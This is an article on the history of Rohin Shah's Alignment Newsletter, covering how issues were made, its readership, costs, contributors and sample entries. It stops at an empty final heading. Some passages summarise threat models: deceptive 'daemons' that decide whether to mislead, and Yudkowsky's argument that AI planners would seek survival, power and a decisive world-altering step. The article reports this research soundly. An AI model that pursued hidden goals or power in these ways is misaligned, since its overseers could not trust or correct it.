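# Keeping up with AI safety research through curated newsletters

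## How the Alignment Newsletter began and how an issue was made (2018)

A research newsletter is a regular email in which an editor tells subscribers what is new in a field. The two best-known examples in AI safety are the Alignment Newsletter, which Rohin Shah ran for 173 numbered issues between April 2018 and July 2022, and the ML Safety Newsletter, which Dan Hendrycks started in 2021. *Newsletters*, an AI Alignment Forum wiki entry by Multicore and Shah, defines them as collected summaries of recent events, posts and academic papers. The work involves curation, which is choosing the few new papers and posts that readers should hear about, and distillation, which is restating research so that readers grasp its main idea in less time than the original takes.

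AI safety research looks for ways to keep AI systems from doing harm, including systems more capable than any that exist yet. Much of it concerns the gap between what designers ask for and what they want. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identifies one key challenge as making sure that a machine learning system's specification leads to the behaviour its designers intended. Researchers often call this problem alignment, which gave Shah's newsletter its name.

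People who want to follow AI safety research have to look in several places. Academics post papers on arXiv, a free online repository, and present them at machine learning conferences. Companies such as OpenAI announce results on their own blogs. Much of the more conceptual work appears only as posts on discussion sites, chiefly LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. A researcher busy with their own project can easily lose track of work outside their subfield.

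### From a seminar to a public email

Shah was a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at UC Berkeley. In his *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), the fullest account of the early period, Shah recalls a CHAI seminar where someone suggested that members take turns collecting new papers and sending them to each other. He already had a system for this and was summarising papers for his own notes, so he offered to do the whole job himself. To save his colleagues more time, he added a quick summary to each item and told them in which cases they should read the original.

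The emails stayed inside the centre for a little under two months, a period that CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) describes as incubation. By the fourth of these emails, Shah had realised he could not summarise every link he found, so he began sending some without summaries. He also sorted the items into more categories.

Shah did not go public at once because he thought of people's willingness to try new things as a limited resource that every new project draws on, and he did not want to use it up on something half-finished. He argued that if two to five earlier newsletters had started and then fizzled out, people would have expected his to fail too and would not have subscribed. So he also privately committed to writing for at least six months, provided that most other people still found the newsletter valuable. He could not point to any good outcome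 from this commitment, though he still thought it was right. He also warned that he was surely rationalising some of these decisions with hindsight. That caution applies to most of the origin story, since nearly all of it comes from his own recollection a year later.

On 9 April 2018 Shah sent the first public issue to himself and one test recipient. He intended the newsletter to give technical AI safety researchers a list of each week's relevant material and help them decide what to read. He later wanted some summaries to be good enough that researchers could skip the original. The index of issues in Shah (2018), *Alignment Newsletter*, shows that he kept close to a weekly pace, with 52 issues before the April 2019 retrospective, even though he had fallen more than a week behind that spring.

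### Making an issue

Shah began an issue by looking for material in other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a website that helps readers sift new arXiv papers. Arxiv Sanity was his main source for academic work, but by April 2019 it had more or less stopped working for him, and he did not know why. Twitter had also become worse, because it showed him more controversial and attention-grabbing posts from outside academia even though he tried not to click on them. He asked his readers to suggest alternatives.

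In practice, "curated" meant that the newsletter covered what Shah happened to see in his feeds, except for work he felt unable to judge. He admitted that he often left out good work in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it is to reason and act well, because he found it hard to understand. Subscribers who assumed the weekly list covered the whole field would have underrated that area.

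Next he decided how much to write about each item, and he wrote nothing about most of them. *The Alignment Newsletter #6* (Shah, 2018), sent on 14 May, listed eight pieces of work. Three had a summary of what the piece did or found, and two of those also had a passage headed "My opinion", in which Shah judged the work or put it in context. The other five had only a title, an author and a link. The Alignment Forum lists the reading time of the whole issue as two minutes.

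Shah came to think that the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature, though it took him a while to see how much they and fuller summaries were worth. He argued that many papers and blog posts are written more to look impressive than to convey facts, and that even honest authors write up the ideas they consider important, so their accounts lean towards the positive. A researcher who had no part in the work can correct for some of this and help a less involved reader see how much the result matters. Shah noticed that nobody supplied this outside view when the newsletter covered his own posts. The one thing he wished he had done before launching was to study existing newsletters in more detail, such as Import AI, a general newsletter about AI.

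He then sorted everything by subject, so a researcher with five minutes could go straight to one heading. Issue 6 had four divisions: technical AI alignment, AI strategy and policy, AI capabilities, and news. The technical alignment division had subdivisions such as "Scalable oversight", which concerns how people can supervise AI systems on tasks that are hard for people to check.

The highlights came before the categories and contained the items that Shah most wanted researchers to know about. Issue 6 had only one. Each highlighted item appeared again under its subject, with a note that the summary was in the highlights, so the subject lists stayed complete.

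Before the first public issue, Shah had moved his reading notes from a Google Doc into a spreadsheet and written a script that generated the email from it. Because he controlled both the data and the code, he could add checks. The script threw an error if an entry had an opinion but no summary, or if the summariser's name was anything other than "Richard", "Dan H" or a blank, which stood for Shah.

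Those two were the first outside contributors. Richard Ngo volunteered in September 2018 to write summaries on a range of topics, and Dan Hendrycks joined soon afterwards to cover robustness and uncertainty. To accommodate Ngo, Shah added a "Summarizer" column to the spreadsheet and changed a few lines of code. Later he created a tag that looked up an earlier entry and inserted the link to it, which he had been doing by hand.

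### The spreadsheet as the product

Shah, whom most subscribers knew for his weekly paper summaries, asked them to think of him as "the guy who maintains a giant spreadsheet of alignment-related papers", and of each newsletter email as the spreadsheet's change log, a list of changes since the last version. The spreadsheet was public and contained every summary from the newsletter, along with a few papers the newsletter had not covered.

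In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah proposed some ways to use this summary database besides reading the email. A researcher starting a literature review could read the summaries in the relevant categories to choose which papers to read in full. Someone who found an interesting new paper could search for its title and read the summary and opinion before deciding whether to read the paper itself. Shah expected most of his summaries to work better for this than the papers' own abstracts. A reader could also search for a concept to find other writing about it. He thought this was most useful for ideas from outside academia, since Google Scholar could already be used for academic ones.

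It is much less clear how far anyone took up the suggestion. Shah used the database a couple of times a week, often to recall what he had once thought of a paper, but he gave good reasons to doubt that others would get as much from it. He had chosen the categories, so they made intuitive sense to him, and he read far more than a typical researcher, so he had more half-remembered papers to look up. On the other hand, he seldom discovered anything new in a spreadsheet he had filled himself, as other people might. The database also had large gaps, with nothing from before 2018 and little on agent foundations, for the same reason the email had little. Those gaps are serious faults for a literature review, because a reviewer needs to know what is missing. Shah considered the coverage pretty good in the subfields he knew best.

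The change-log idea explains some otherwise odd features of the email. A list of bare links makes a dull newsletter, but each link was also a row that someone might search for two years later. The email also kept summary and opinion strictly separate, so a colleague who disagreed with Shah's judgement of a paper could ignore the opinion and still use the summary.

### An entry from May 2018

The single highlight of issue 6 shows what a short entry could add. Its background is *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper that had appeared twelve days earlier. According to its abstract, useful AI systems will need to learn complex human goals. One way to teach such goals is to have people judge, during training, which behaviours are safe and useful, but this can fail when the task is too complicated for a person to judge. The paper proposes having two AI systems argue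 against each other in front of a human judge, in the hope that following an argument is easier than assessing the task directly.

Shah's highlight was a forum post about this paper by the LessWrong user Vaniver, who had played several rounds of a debate game that OpenAI had released on a website. According to the two-sentence summary, Vaniver came away more optimistic about debate, but still worried that the technique's success "relies on the toy examples being toy", meaning that it might not work on harder problems. No abstract could have contained this reaction, because it came from an outsider who had tried the method.

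In his opinion on the post, Shah wrote that he had not played that particular game and was interested to see which strategies emerged. He also admitted that he had at first found it quite unintuitive how a debate picks out one path through a tree of arguments. Each claim rests on further claims, any of which an opponent might attack, so the possible arguments form a tree, but an actual debate follows only one line of attack to its end. Shah thought that concrete examples like Vaniver's would have helped him, so the post may help a researcher who finds the paper's central mechanism obscure. The entry also lists the original paper as a prerequisite, so a newcomer knows to read it first.

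The summary is still thin. It leaves out which games Vaniver played and what the winning strategies were, so readers have to go to the post for those details. That fits the newsletter's aim in 2018 of helping readers decide what to read.

Another entry in the same issue covers a question about "daemons" from Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate paper. A daemon here is a part of an AI system that emerges during training and pursues a different goal from the one the designers specified. Shah summarizes Christiano's reasoning in a few lines. A daemon that means to cause trouble has to compute, each time, whether to solve its problem honestly or to mislead. A program that simply solved the problem would be faster, so choosing the fastest program should get rid of daemons. Christiano turned this intuition into a formal open question, which asks whether a daemon can ever arise if one always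 picks the smallest boolean circuit (a network of elementary logic gates) that solves a problem.

Shah's opinion here gives readers more than his opinion on debate. He said that he still did not know what to think about daemons, and that they seemed unlikely to arise in the neural networks of 2018 but could arise in larger ones. He wrote that the vast majority of research at the time would not solve the problem, because the fault lies in the training process and most research worked on the training signal, the feedback a system gets on how well it is doing. This explanation would show a reader new to daemons why the topic might deserve more attention than it was getting.

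### No strong criticism in public

Both opinions are mild because Shah had a policy, from the start, of avoiding strong critiques of any particular piece of research. His main reason was that he did not trust his own harsh judgements. If he had a negative impression of a paper or a research agenda, he predicted with about 90% probability that his opinion would improve after talking to the authors. He expected the same to be true of any summariser, because authors know more about why their approach might work than they manage to write down.

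The 90% is Shah's forecast of how his own opinion would change, not a count of actual conversations, and it is unclear why his opinion would improve. The authors might tell him something true that the paper had left out. But authors also advocate for their work, and most people find it hard to keep a harsh view after an hour of friendly explanation. Shah's case for writing opinions assumed that authors overrate their work, which gives him some reason to discount what they tell him in person.

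His other reasons depended less on who was right. He thought the newsletter probably shaped the views of a significant fraction of the people thinking about AI safety. This created a risk of information cascades, where a belief spreads because people see others holding it. He also feared that if he attacked a view he disagreed with, he would inevitably attack a caricature of it, in front of readers who might never see the original. And he did not want to alienate people, whether or not his criticism was accurate.

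Shah conceded that the rule had a real drawback, since leaving out some of what he believed made him more likely to give readers a false impression by accident. It also limited disagreement in the newsletter, and disagreement is one of the main ways a field makes intellectual progress. That worried him less, because he argued more forcefully on the Alignment Forum, by email and in person. He suspected that he was losing readers too, since arguments are more fun to read than dry summaries, but he did not know whether having fewer readers would be bad.

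One reader who commented on the retrospective found the policy sensible for a newsletter but said that, without strong negative opinions to object to, they seldom felt an urgent need to correct anything. Shah had adopted the policy partly because he might be wrong, but it also made readers less likely to tell him when he was.

The script produced two editions from the same spreadsheet, one for CHAI's researchers and one for the public. Shah put any strong critique only in the internal edition, so only his colleagues could tell from the opinion alone whether he had doubts about a paper or no complaint against it. Public subscribers were also the readers least able to ask him.

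## What the newsletter cost and whom it helped: the 2019 review

A year after the first public issue, Shah tried to work out whether the newsletter had been worth his time. He had subscriber figures from Mailchimp, his email service, an estimate of his own hours, and informal feedback from readers. He had no measure of what readers had learned and no comparison with researchers who did not read it. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he introduced his discussion of impact as a failed attempt to assess it.

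### Reach

On 5 April 2019 the newsletter had 889 subscribers. Typically, just over 50% of recipients (about 450 people) opened an issue, and 10 to 15% (90 to 130 people) clicked a link in it. Shah understood these open and click-through rates to be very high for a mailing list, but he suspected that online shops lower the average because they gain from sending a lot of email that few people open. The figures leave out anyone who read the newsletter on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or Twitter. They are also a weak guide to value, because a person can open an email and close it at once, and a reader who finds a summary good enough to replace the paper won't click the link.

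The list gained 887 subscribers over the year, 520 of them in the seven weeks when it grew by more than 25. Shah did nothing to publicise the newsletter after the initial announcement, so several of the later jumps came from other people's recommendations. One of these was Rosie Campbell's *Ai Newsletters* (2018), a blog post about her favourite AI newsletters. Campbell found that the most helpful ones came from individuals working in the field, and she pointed readers short of time to Shah's highlights section. She also worked at CHAI, so she praised the newsletter as an insider.

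| Between issues | Subscribers | Shah's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 to 141 | Initial announcement |
| 3 and 4 | 148 to 238 | Probably still the announcement |
| 14 and 15 | 328 to 405 | He no longer knew |
| 16 and 17 | 412 to 524 | A tweet by Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, about his favourite newsletters |
| 17 and 18 | 524 to 553 | A post on the blog Slate Star Codex, and LessWrong's promotion of issue 13 |
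| 18 and 19 | 553 to 590 | After-effects of the previous two weeks |
| 30 and 31 | 653 to 689 | Campbell's blog post |

Shah matched jumps in subscribers to causes by their timing, which is reasonable for a jump of 112 in the week of a tweet but less so for a jump of 29. If he was right about all of them, recommendations brought in about a quarter of the list. Another 200 people joined by word of mouth between issue 31 and April 2019.

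Over the year, the open and click-through rates fell while the total numbers of opens and clicks rose. Shah's main guess was that the keenest people had subscribed first. Readers might also have been getting bored without unsubscribing. The rates had held steady in the last few months, which is evidence against boredom, but he noted that keener readers arriving by word of mouth could have hidden it. He could have checked with data on individual subscribers but said he did not care enough to.

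### Who the subscribers were

The total of 889 subscribers puzzled him, because he estimated that technical safety, strategy and policy researchers would make up only 100 to 200 of them even if most had subscribed. By that estimate, at least three quarters of the list were people he was not writing for.

To find out more, he drew 25 subscribers at random and looked them up. He had met eight of them and heard of two more. His rough categories were:

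- researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future (6)
- people he could not easily find (5)
- members of the existential-risk community (4)
- students (3)
- people interested in AI and existential risk (3)
- AI researchers sympathetic to concerns about existential risk (2)
- people involved with AI startups (2)

The community members and sympathetic AI researchers make up six of the 25, which would scale up to about 210 of the 889 subscribers. That is close to the top of Shah's estimate for the field, but the sample is too small to confirm it. With the usual margin of error, the number could be anywhere from about 100 to about 390. Shah was most struck that he found it very hard to see why anyone he did not already know had subscribed.

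A commenter estimated the number another way, starting with effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. Its annual survey drew about 2,500 responses, from which the commenter guessed a community of roughly 10,000. About 16% of respondents ranked AI risk as a top priority, and if half of those were considering a career in the field, that would make about 1,000 people. Shah found this roughly plausible, though from his own experience he would have guessed that only 100 to 200 people were trying to enter the field. The match with 889 is partly luck, because the commenter thought the survey might reach anywhere from 10% to 70% of the community, which gives a range of about 300 to 2,000 people.

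Shah was surprised that outsiders got anything from the newsletter, because he relied on jargon and shared intuitions that he did not explain. He offered four possible reasons. The newsletter might be easier to follow than he thought, readers might use it only to find interesting papers, the summaries might make readers think they understood when they did not, or readers might enjoy feeling part of an elite that knows the jargon. He considered only the first plausible, and a few readers had told him that the newsletter was reasonably easy to follow. Their reports cannot rule out the third reason, though, since readers who wrongly thought they understood would say the same thing.

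### The hours, and what would repay them

Each issue took Shah about 15 hours. Ngo and Hendrycks together added another two to five hours, which roughly offset the extra work of writing increasingly detailed summaries. Shah spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter over the year.

Much of that was reading he would have done anyway, so he separately counted the extra hours he spent only because the newsletter existed. At first these came to four or five a week, since he wanted to read and summarise a lot of papers for his own benefit. By April 2019 he was less keen to read so much, and the extra hours had risen to eight to ten a week, although the total per issue had not changed. He put the year's extra hours at 300 to 400, about as much time as he had spent on two of his research projects combined, including the resulting papers, blog posts and talks.

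When a commenter suggested that editing the newsletter could become a full-time job, Shah replied that he could decide in about five minutes whether an item belonged, but that reading and summarising took much longer. He expected that full-time work would roughly double the newsletter's length and that people would not read most of it.

Shah did not calculate how much benefit would justify his hours, but it can be estimated from his figures. He spent 300 to 400 extra hours writing for 100 to 200 researchers, so the newsletter would need to save each of them between 1.5 hours (300 ÷ 200) and 4 hours (400 ÷ 100) a year to make up for that time. That is about two to five minutes per issue, or perhaps one paper a year that a researcher decides not to read.

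Several corrections raise the figure. Counting the hours Ngo and Hendrycks spent on the thirty or so issues after they joined would raise the top of the range to about five and a half hours. If Shah kept putting in extra hours at his spring 2019 rate, another year of the newsletter would have to save each researcher about two to five hours, even without counting Ngo and Hendrycks' time. If only half of the researchers read it, each reader must save twice as much. These savings must also come on top of the time spent reading, which at ten minutes an issue is almost nine hours a year, more than any of these thresholds before the doubling.

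The calculation also treats an hour of Shah's time as equal to an hour of anyone else's, and it leaves out any benefit to the other 700 or so subscribers. Its largest omission is any benefit besides saved time, which was only part of the aim. Reading about a subfield they would otherwise have ignored takes researchers time, but it may give them a better idea or help them avoid a mistake. The calculation does show that a modest benefit to the researchers would have been enough to justify the newsletter, so the doubt was about whether they were getting that benefit.

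### Five possible benefits

*Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* lists five sources of value. Shah had started the newsletter mainly to teach technical researchers about areas outside their own subfield, and he still expected most of its value to come from that, though he thought it entirely possible that it did not do this at all. He inferred that people in the field must be getting something from it because they thanked him so often. One commenter was more specific, saying they did not know how they would find all the new papers and posts without the newsletter. A bare list of links could also have helped with that.

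Shah had at first expected the newsletter to do little for newcomers trying to build up knowledge without a mentor, but had since become less sure. The best support for this use came from a second-year college student hoping for a career in computing ethics, who had begun to build a base of knowledge by looking up whatever they did not understand in a summary. The student also laughed at the theory about feeling part of an elite, but admitted that it might describe them for now. Another commenter was not seriously involved in AI research but skimmed the newsletter so that they could catch up from the archive if that changed in a few years.

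Two of the benefits concerned reputation. Shah hoped that careful writing about current AI would improve other AI researchers' opinion of AI safety, and that it would give people good reason to listen to him and to CHAI later. He had not foreseen either effect because he had not expected so many readers. The newsletter had become what he was best known for, and he was fairly confident that both effects were real, but he judged that reputation alone would not have justified his time. The six researchers in his sample with no visible interest in existential risk are the right audience for the first effect, though their subscriptions do not show that their opinion of the field improved.

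Shah knew so little about the newsletter's value to subscribers outside long-term safety and strategy work that he counted it as zero. Yet most of the six readers who described its value to them in the LessWrong comments belonged to this group or to the newcomers. Four said they were laypeople, students or not seriously involved in research. One of them, who helped with infrastructure for technical people, read it now and then to follow overall trends. Another connected with only some entries, usually those with an analogy to something familiar, but said that seeing how the summariser's view differed from the paper's helped them keep a sense of "the shape of the field". The public comments therefore give more support for a benefit Shah left out of his estimate than for the one he cared about most.

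A commenter wondered whether casual readers used LessWrong while serious ones subscribed by email. Shah replied that plenty of email subscribers skimmed too. He expected skimmers to far outnumber thorough readers everywhere, so hearing from a few skimmers was little evidence that there were no thorough readers.

### Silence, a survey and a verdict

Excluding comments from one colleague at CHAI, Shah received a comment on the newsletter's content about once every three or four weeks. He did not know why there were so few. Readers might have been using the newsletter as a reading list, which would give them nothing to argue with. Or they might have agreed with what he wrote, but if they already believed it, he was accomplishing little. He thought it most likely that readers were learning new things and agreeing with them. Even that worried him, because he shared an intuition of the LessWrong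 user Raemon that people who learn this way do not learn much.

One frequent reader had a more mundane explanation for the lack of comments. Most people who would care about a given paper read the newsletter by email and would never see a comment on the forum, while forum readers might have no interest in that paper. If that is right, the lack of comments is almost no evidence about whether the newsletter was useful. The reader suggested giving each important paper its own post, with Shah's summary and opinion, so that people could discuss it there. Shah doubted that many others would comment but thought it worth trying. Shah also liked a proposal from the user digital_carver for a monthly "feedback week", based on the idea that a fixed time prompts people to act more than a standing invitation does.

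Shah also asked readers to fill in a three-minute survey, and he ran another with his 2021 review. He published some survey results as average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. Readers rated the newsletter as a whole well above any of its components, and he suggested this was because each person valued one or two parts and ignored the rest. The long summaries were rated lowest, which surprised him because people had told him, unprompted, that they especially liked them. Readers who volunteer praise may differ from other readers, which is a reason for caution about the thanks he relied on. The ratings are also limited as evidence, because they measure how much people liked the newsletter rather than whether it improved their research.

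Shah concluded that the newsletter probably provided a lot of value and was worth its cost, but he saw a "non-negligible chance" that he would reverse this if he understood what readers got from it. He could imagine stopping, so to avoid an abrupt end he made a rolling commitment to write for at least three more months, as long as most other people thought the newsletter valuable. In *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021), he wrote that he was as uncertain about its impact as before and still endorsed what he had said in 2019.

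### The risk of information cascades

The only possible harm Shah thought important enough to discuss was an information cascade, which was also one of his reasons for avoiding strong criticism. He said nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter. If an issue contained a mistaken claim and fifty researchers accepted it, each would meet colleagues who also believed it and grow more confident, as if they had all checked it separately, when they had all got it from the same email.

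Shah was not very worried. The newsletter covered so much that some readers were bound to forget any single idea, so only big ideas that he repeated often could spread this way. The clearest candidate was his general opposition to the picture of AI risk associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, but that picture still seemed common among researchers. He would also have been surprised if established researchers adopted a whole paradigm solely because others held it, though he allowed that they might give too much weight to what others believed.

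That last concession weakens his case considerably, since a cascade happens when people put too much weight on each other's agreement. His example shows only that one year of the newsletter had not displaced a view that predated it. The argument from forgetting also casts doubt on the newsletter's benefits, because readers who retain too little for a wrong idea to take hold may also retain too little of the right ones.

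A commenter on *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* thought the risk very low and gave three reasons:

- Readers can see that an opinion is Shah's and differs from that of the paper's authors, which discourages uncritical agreement. Shah answered that the same is true of journalism, and people still agree uncritically with journalists. Those people are mostly not experts, but he was worried about researchers reading outside their own area, who are in a somewhat similar position.
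- Some ideas in the newsletter ought to become widely accepted. If none ever did, either the field would be failing to settle questions or the newsletter would be leaving out the ideas on which it might settle. Shah agreed that he would want his correct opinions to spread, but the question was what happens when he is wrong.
- People in this field are unusually alert to cascades. Shah said this was his main reason for not worrying much, and that he was not confident it was enough.

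The same commenter proposed having more people write summaries and opinions. Two contributors could then publish different opinions of the same paper, which would probably stop a cascade about that paper and remind readers to judge other papers for themselves. This would work because readers who saw two informed people disagree would not mistake one view for a consensus. But two people would have had to read the same paper closely, in a year when Shah already expected more new work than he could keep up with.

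When a reader asked for a yearly overview, Shah suggested an option that would take less work: picking the most interesting papers from someone else's annual review of the alignment literature and looking up their summaries in his database. This would show another person's view of what mattered, and might turn up a paper on agent foundations that Shah had never summarised. The reader also wanted to know whether Shah still thought, a year later, that the papers he had singled out were important. Shah considered writing an overview every 25 issues, partly to test this. He believed his opinions were becoming more stable, mainly because he had been new to the field when he started the newsletter.

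## Longer explanations, fewer papers and the last issue (2019 to 2022)

By the summer of 2019 Shah could no longer send the newsletter every week, so it went out every other week, and he had a backlog of more than 100 articles that he probably wanted to include. In *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2019), posted on 21 August, he noted that more work was coming out than before, but most of his reasons concerned his own situation. Other projects seemed more important, he had grown more optimistic about them, and he found reading papers less useful than when he started. By the spring, that last change had already roughly doubled the extra hours he spent on the newsletter.

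By 2021 he had forgotten the slow summer and could not think why he had reached only issue 145, when three years of weekly issues should have made about 157. He found much of the explanation in his own call for contributors.

### Recruiting other writers

Shah asked for people who would choose articles that interested them and write both the summary and the opinion. He wanted to save time, but he also thought he had developed idiosyncratic beliefs and now tended to read other people's posts from his own point of view. He expected to do worse than before at an Ideological Turing Test, in which a person tries to state an opponent's position well enough to pass for someone who holds it. More writers would add more points of view, which a reader had suggested that spring to protect against information cascades.

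Applicants wrote a sample summary and opinion, which Shah expected to take one to four hours. He looked for people likely to contribute at least 20 summaries, including four in the first month while they learned the work. He made an exception for experts in subjects the newsletter rarely covered, such as formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification), if they were likely to cover the relevant papers for six months.

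He had not thought much about pay, but he expected he could get a grant for it. He saw a small risk that the paperwork and taxes would use up the time he saved. He also wanted a publisher to assemble each issue, have it proofread and update the database. These tasks took him about half an hour an issue, but he hoped the publisher would also improve the design, test different versions on readers and do some publicity.

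Five weeks later, CHAI announced that everyone who helped could take payment, that eight people were actively writing summaries, and that Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher. In March 2020 a new design made the email look less like a wall of text. Meanwhile, Xiaohu Zhu had offered to translate the newsletter into Mandarin, which Shah hoped would bring in more Chinese AI researchers, and Robert Miles had recorded the audio version, Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*.

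By spring 2021, nine people besides Shah could in theory contribute, six of whom had joined after the call. More than half had stopped writing summaries and the rest wrote them only occasionally, so Shah was again writing most of the content.

He still thought the scheme had worked. The newsletter had returned to a weekly schedule, he had spent less time on it, and training people had been even easier than he expected. Most of the new contributors had written a fair number of good summaries before they drifted away. Continuing the scheme would have meant recruiting replacements occasionally, and he chose not to because he now wanted a newsletter about his own views that covered fewer papers.

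This is a fair account of the time he saved. The scheme was less successful at his other aim, widening the range of opinion, because the wider range lasted only as long as the contributors stayed. Shah did not try to restore it. He had sought more writers partly because his own views had become idiosyncratic, but two years later he was content to build the newsletter around them.

### Twice the opens, the same number of clicks

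In spring 2021 the newsletter had 2,443 subscribers, though Shah had still done nothing to publicise it. The typical open rate was about 39% and the click-through rate was about 4%, so about 950 people opened an issue and about 100 clicked a link. The number of opens had roughly doubled from about 450 in 2019, but the number of clicks was still within the 2019 range of 90 to 130.

He was not too worried about the lower rates, and gave several explanations:

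- People's interests change, and many of those who lose interest stop opening the emails without unsubscribing.
- New subscribers are probably keener to open an email, and a newsletter without publicity has fewer of them.
- He covered fewer items, so each issue had fewer chances to catch someone's interest.
- His summaries explained more, so readers had less need of the original.

The first two can account for the fall in the open rate, but they do not explain the fall in clicks very well. People who have drifted away do not open the email, but the share of clicks among those who did open it also fell, from between 20% and 30% to about 10%. Fewer items and fuller summaries explain that better. If the summaries were the main cause, the fall is good news, because readers were getting what they needed from the email. The newer readers may also have been more casual.

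The open rate may be unreliable. Early in the pandemic it alternated between under 20% and over 40%, never falling in between, and Shah could not work out why. That looks more like a fault in delivery or counting than a change in readers' habits.

Subscriber growth then seems to have slowed. Shah had gained more than 1,500 subscribers in the two years between his reviews, but in May 2022 he had a little over 2,600, perhaps 200 more than a year earlier.

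### Advertisements and explanations

Shah wrote two kinds of summary, which he called advertisements and explanations. An advertisement states a paper's problem and results without really explaining how the researchers got them, and its main purpose is to help readers decide whether to read the paper. An explanation also gives the key insights behind the results, defines the jargon and includes examples, so that readers can learn from the paper without reading it. The two sentences in issue 6 about Vaniver's debate games were an advertisement.

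Over time he wrote fewer advertisements and more explanations. He sometimes gave a whole issue to one subject. One covered biological anchors, a method of forecasting when AI will transform the world by comparing the computation it needs with the computation brains and evolution have used. Another covered Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of describing an agent and its environment. Cartesian frames are part of agent foundations, a subject he had often left out in the first year.

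### How an explanation worked: the scaling-law entry

Issue 173, from July 2022, contains a good example. It covers *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind asked how developers should use a fixed amount of computation to train a language model. Developers can make the model larger by giving it more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or train it on more text. The answer described here is the one researchers had in 2022.

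Shah gave the main finding first and then told readers that they could safely skip to his opinion, because the rest was quantitative detail. For those who stayed, he went through the reasoning. Let C be the compute, N the best number of parameters for that compute, and D the best amount of data. He assumed that both grow as a power of compute:

N = p × C^a

D = q × C^b

Here p and q are constants. The compute for each training step is proportional to N, and the number of steps is proportional to D, so total compute is proportional to N × D. Multiplying the two formulas gives a constant times C^(a+b), which is proportional to C only if a + b = 1. Any growth in compute that does not go into a larger model therefore goes into more data, so only a remains to be determined.

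Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways. In the one Shah liked best, they fixed a compute budget and trained models of several sizes, using less data for larger models to keep compute equal. They recorded each model's final loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss is high if the model is too small or has too little data, so they fitted a parabola to the results and took its lowest point as the best size for that budget. They repeated this for several budgets, fitted a curve through the lowest points, and got a = 0.49. Their other methods gave 0.5 and 0.46.

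Shah rounded this to a = b = 0.5 and compared it with the original scaling-law paper's estimates of a = 0.74 and b = 0.26. He worked out what each pair of exponents implied for a developer with ten times the compute. The row below for a hundredfold increase applies the same exponents again.

| Increase in compute | Original estimate (0.74 and 0.26) | Hoffmann and colleagues (0.5 and 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
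| 10 times | Model 5.5 times larger, 1.8 times the data | Model 3.2 times larger, 3.2 times the data |
| 100 times | Model 30 times larger, 3.3 times the data | Model 10 times larger, 10 times the data |

DeepMind tested the new estimate by building a model called Chinchilla. It had a quarter as many parameters as Gopher, DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, and four times as much training data, so training it took the same compute. It did better than Gopher on a wide variety of measures.

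Shah also made a mistake in the entry, writing that existing models were "significantly overtrained" when, by his own figures, they had been trained on too little data for their size. A reader could catch this by following the calculation, which an advertisement would have left out.

Shah thought the result should lead someone who extrapolates from past progress to expect advanced AI sooner, because developers could now get better capabilities from the same compute. The effect on the biological anchors forecast is more complicated, because part of that method starts from the number of parameters a transformative system would need. If a is 0.5, the compute needed grows with the square of the model's size, so a model ten times larger takes 100 times the compute, compared with about 22 times under the original exponents. Changing that input alone therefore moves the forecast later. A forecaster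 could offset this by assuming a smaller model would be enough, but Shah saw no obvious reason in the paper to do so, and he thought this method perhaps did point to a later date overall.

### Choosing papers by fit

In 2019 Shah worried that there would soon be too much to summarise. Two years later his summaries were longer and he covered fewer papers in each issue, because he had become more opinionated about what alignment researchers needed to know. He chose articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of the field, and said other researchers would probably pick quite a different set, especially of academic papers.

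He thought this happened because his views settled soon after the first review. In 2021 he still felt good about what he had said in a conversation from August 2019, but he doubted that at the time of that conversation he would have endorsed a similar one from a year earlier.

As a result, the newsletter had become a worse overview of the field, though Shah thought it was still a pretty good one. He also warned readers not to treat it as an evaluation of people's work, even if they deferred to him completely. He was often wrong, by his own standards, about how important a piece of work was, and he chose items, especially the highlights, for how useful their ideas would be to other researchers. Small advances on a known problem, such as learning from human feedback, could matter a great deal to the world but not be worth a researcher's time to read about.

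The change also weakened his earlier argument that readers would forget any single idea before it could start an information cascade. By 2021 the newsletter covered fewer ideas, explained them at greater length and favoured those that fitted his framework, so a mistake in that framework was more likely to spread. His warning would help only readers who saw and remembered it.

Shah did not shut out views he disagreed with, however. Issue 171, from January 2022, opens with a debate between Ngo, his former contributor, and Yudkowsky, who is known for his pessimism about AI. Shah set out Yudkowsky's argument in four steps:

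1. Developers will keep improving AI until it is generally intelligent. Then either it destroys the world, or someone uses it to take a decisive step that stops others from doing so.
2. Either outcome requires plans with an enormous effect on the world, and the simplest way to get such plans is a system that forecasts consequences and searches for ways around obstacles.
3. Developers select systems for impressive results. This will eventually produce such planners but does not control what they aim at, and most goals would lead them to seek survival and power.
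4. None of the remedies people have proposed would prevent this.

Ngo replied that people might use AI to do better alignment research without making it capable of destroying the world, or build systems that state plans but never carry them out. Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to help that much with alignment research would almost certainly be dangerous already, and that a plan people do not understand can kill them no matter who carries it out.

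Shah explained why he was more optimistic only after this. He agreed that powerful planning was the frightening part, but he thought Ngo's measures might keep people safe up to the level of intelligence at which AI could take the decisive step. He also saw a fair chance that AI would have good enough goals without much alignment effort, and he expected some agreement not to do the riskiest things. He wished the two had spent more time on whether an AI that is not dangerous could do better alignment research, since he thought much of the disagreement depended on it. He also linked to someone else's summary of the debate, with different emphases. Shah had firm views of his own, but he could evidently still describe an opposing view carefully, at least when he thought it was worth the space.

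### The last two issues

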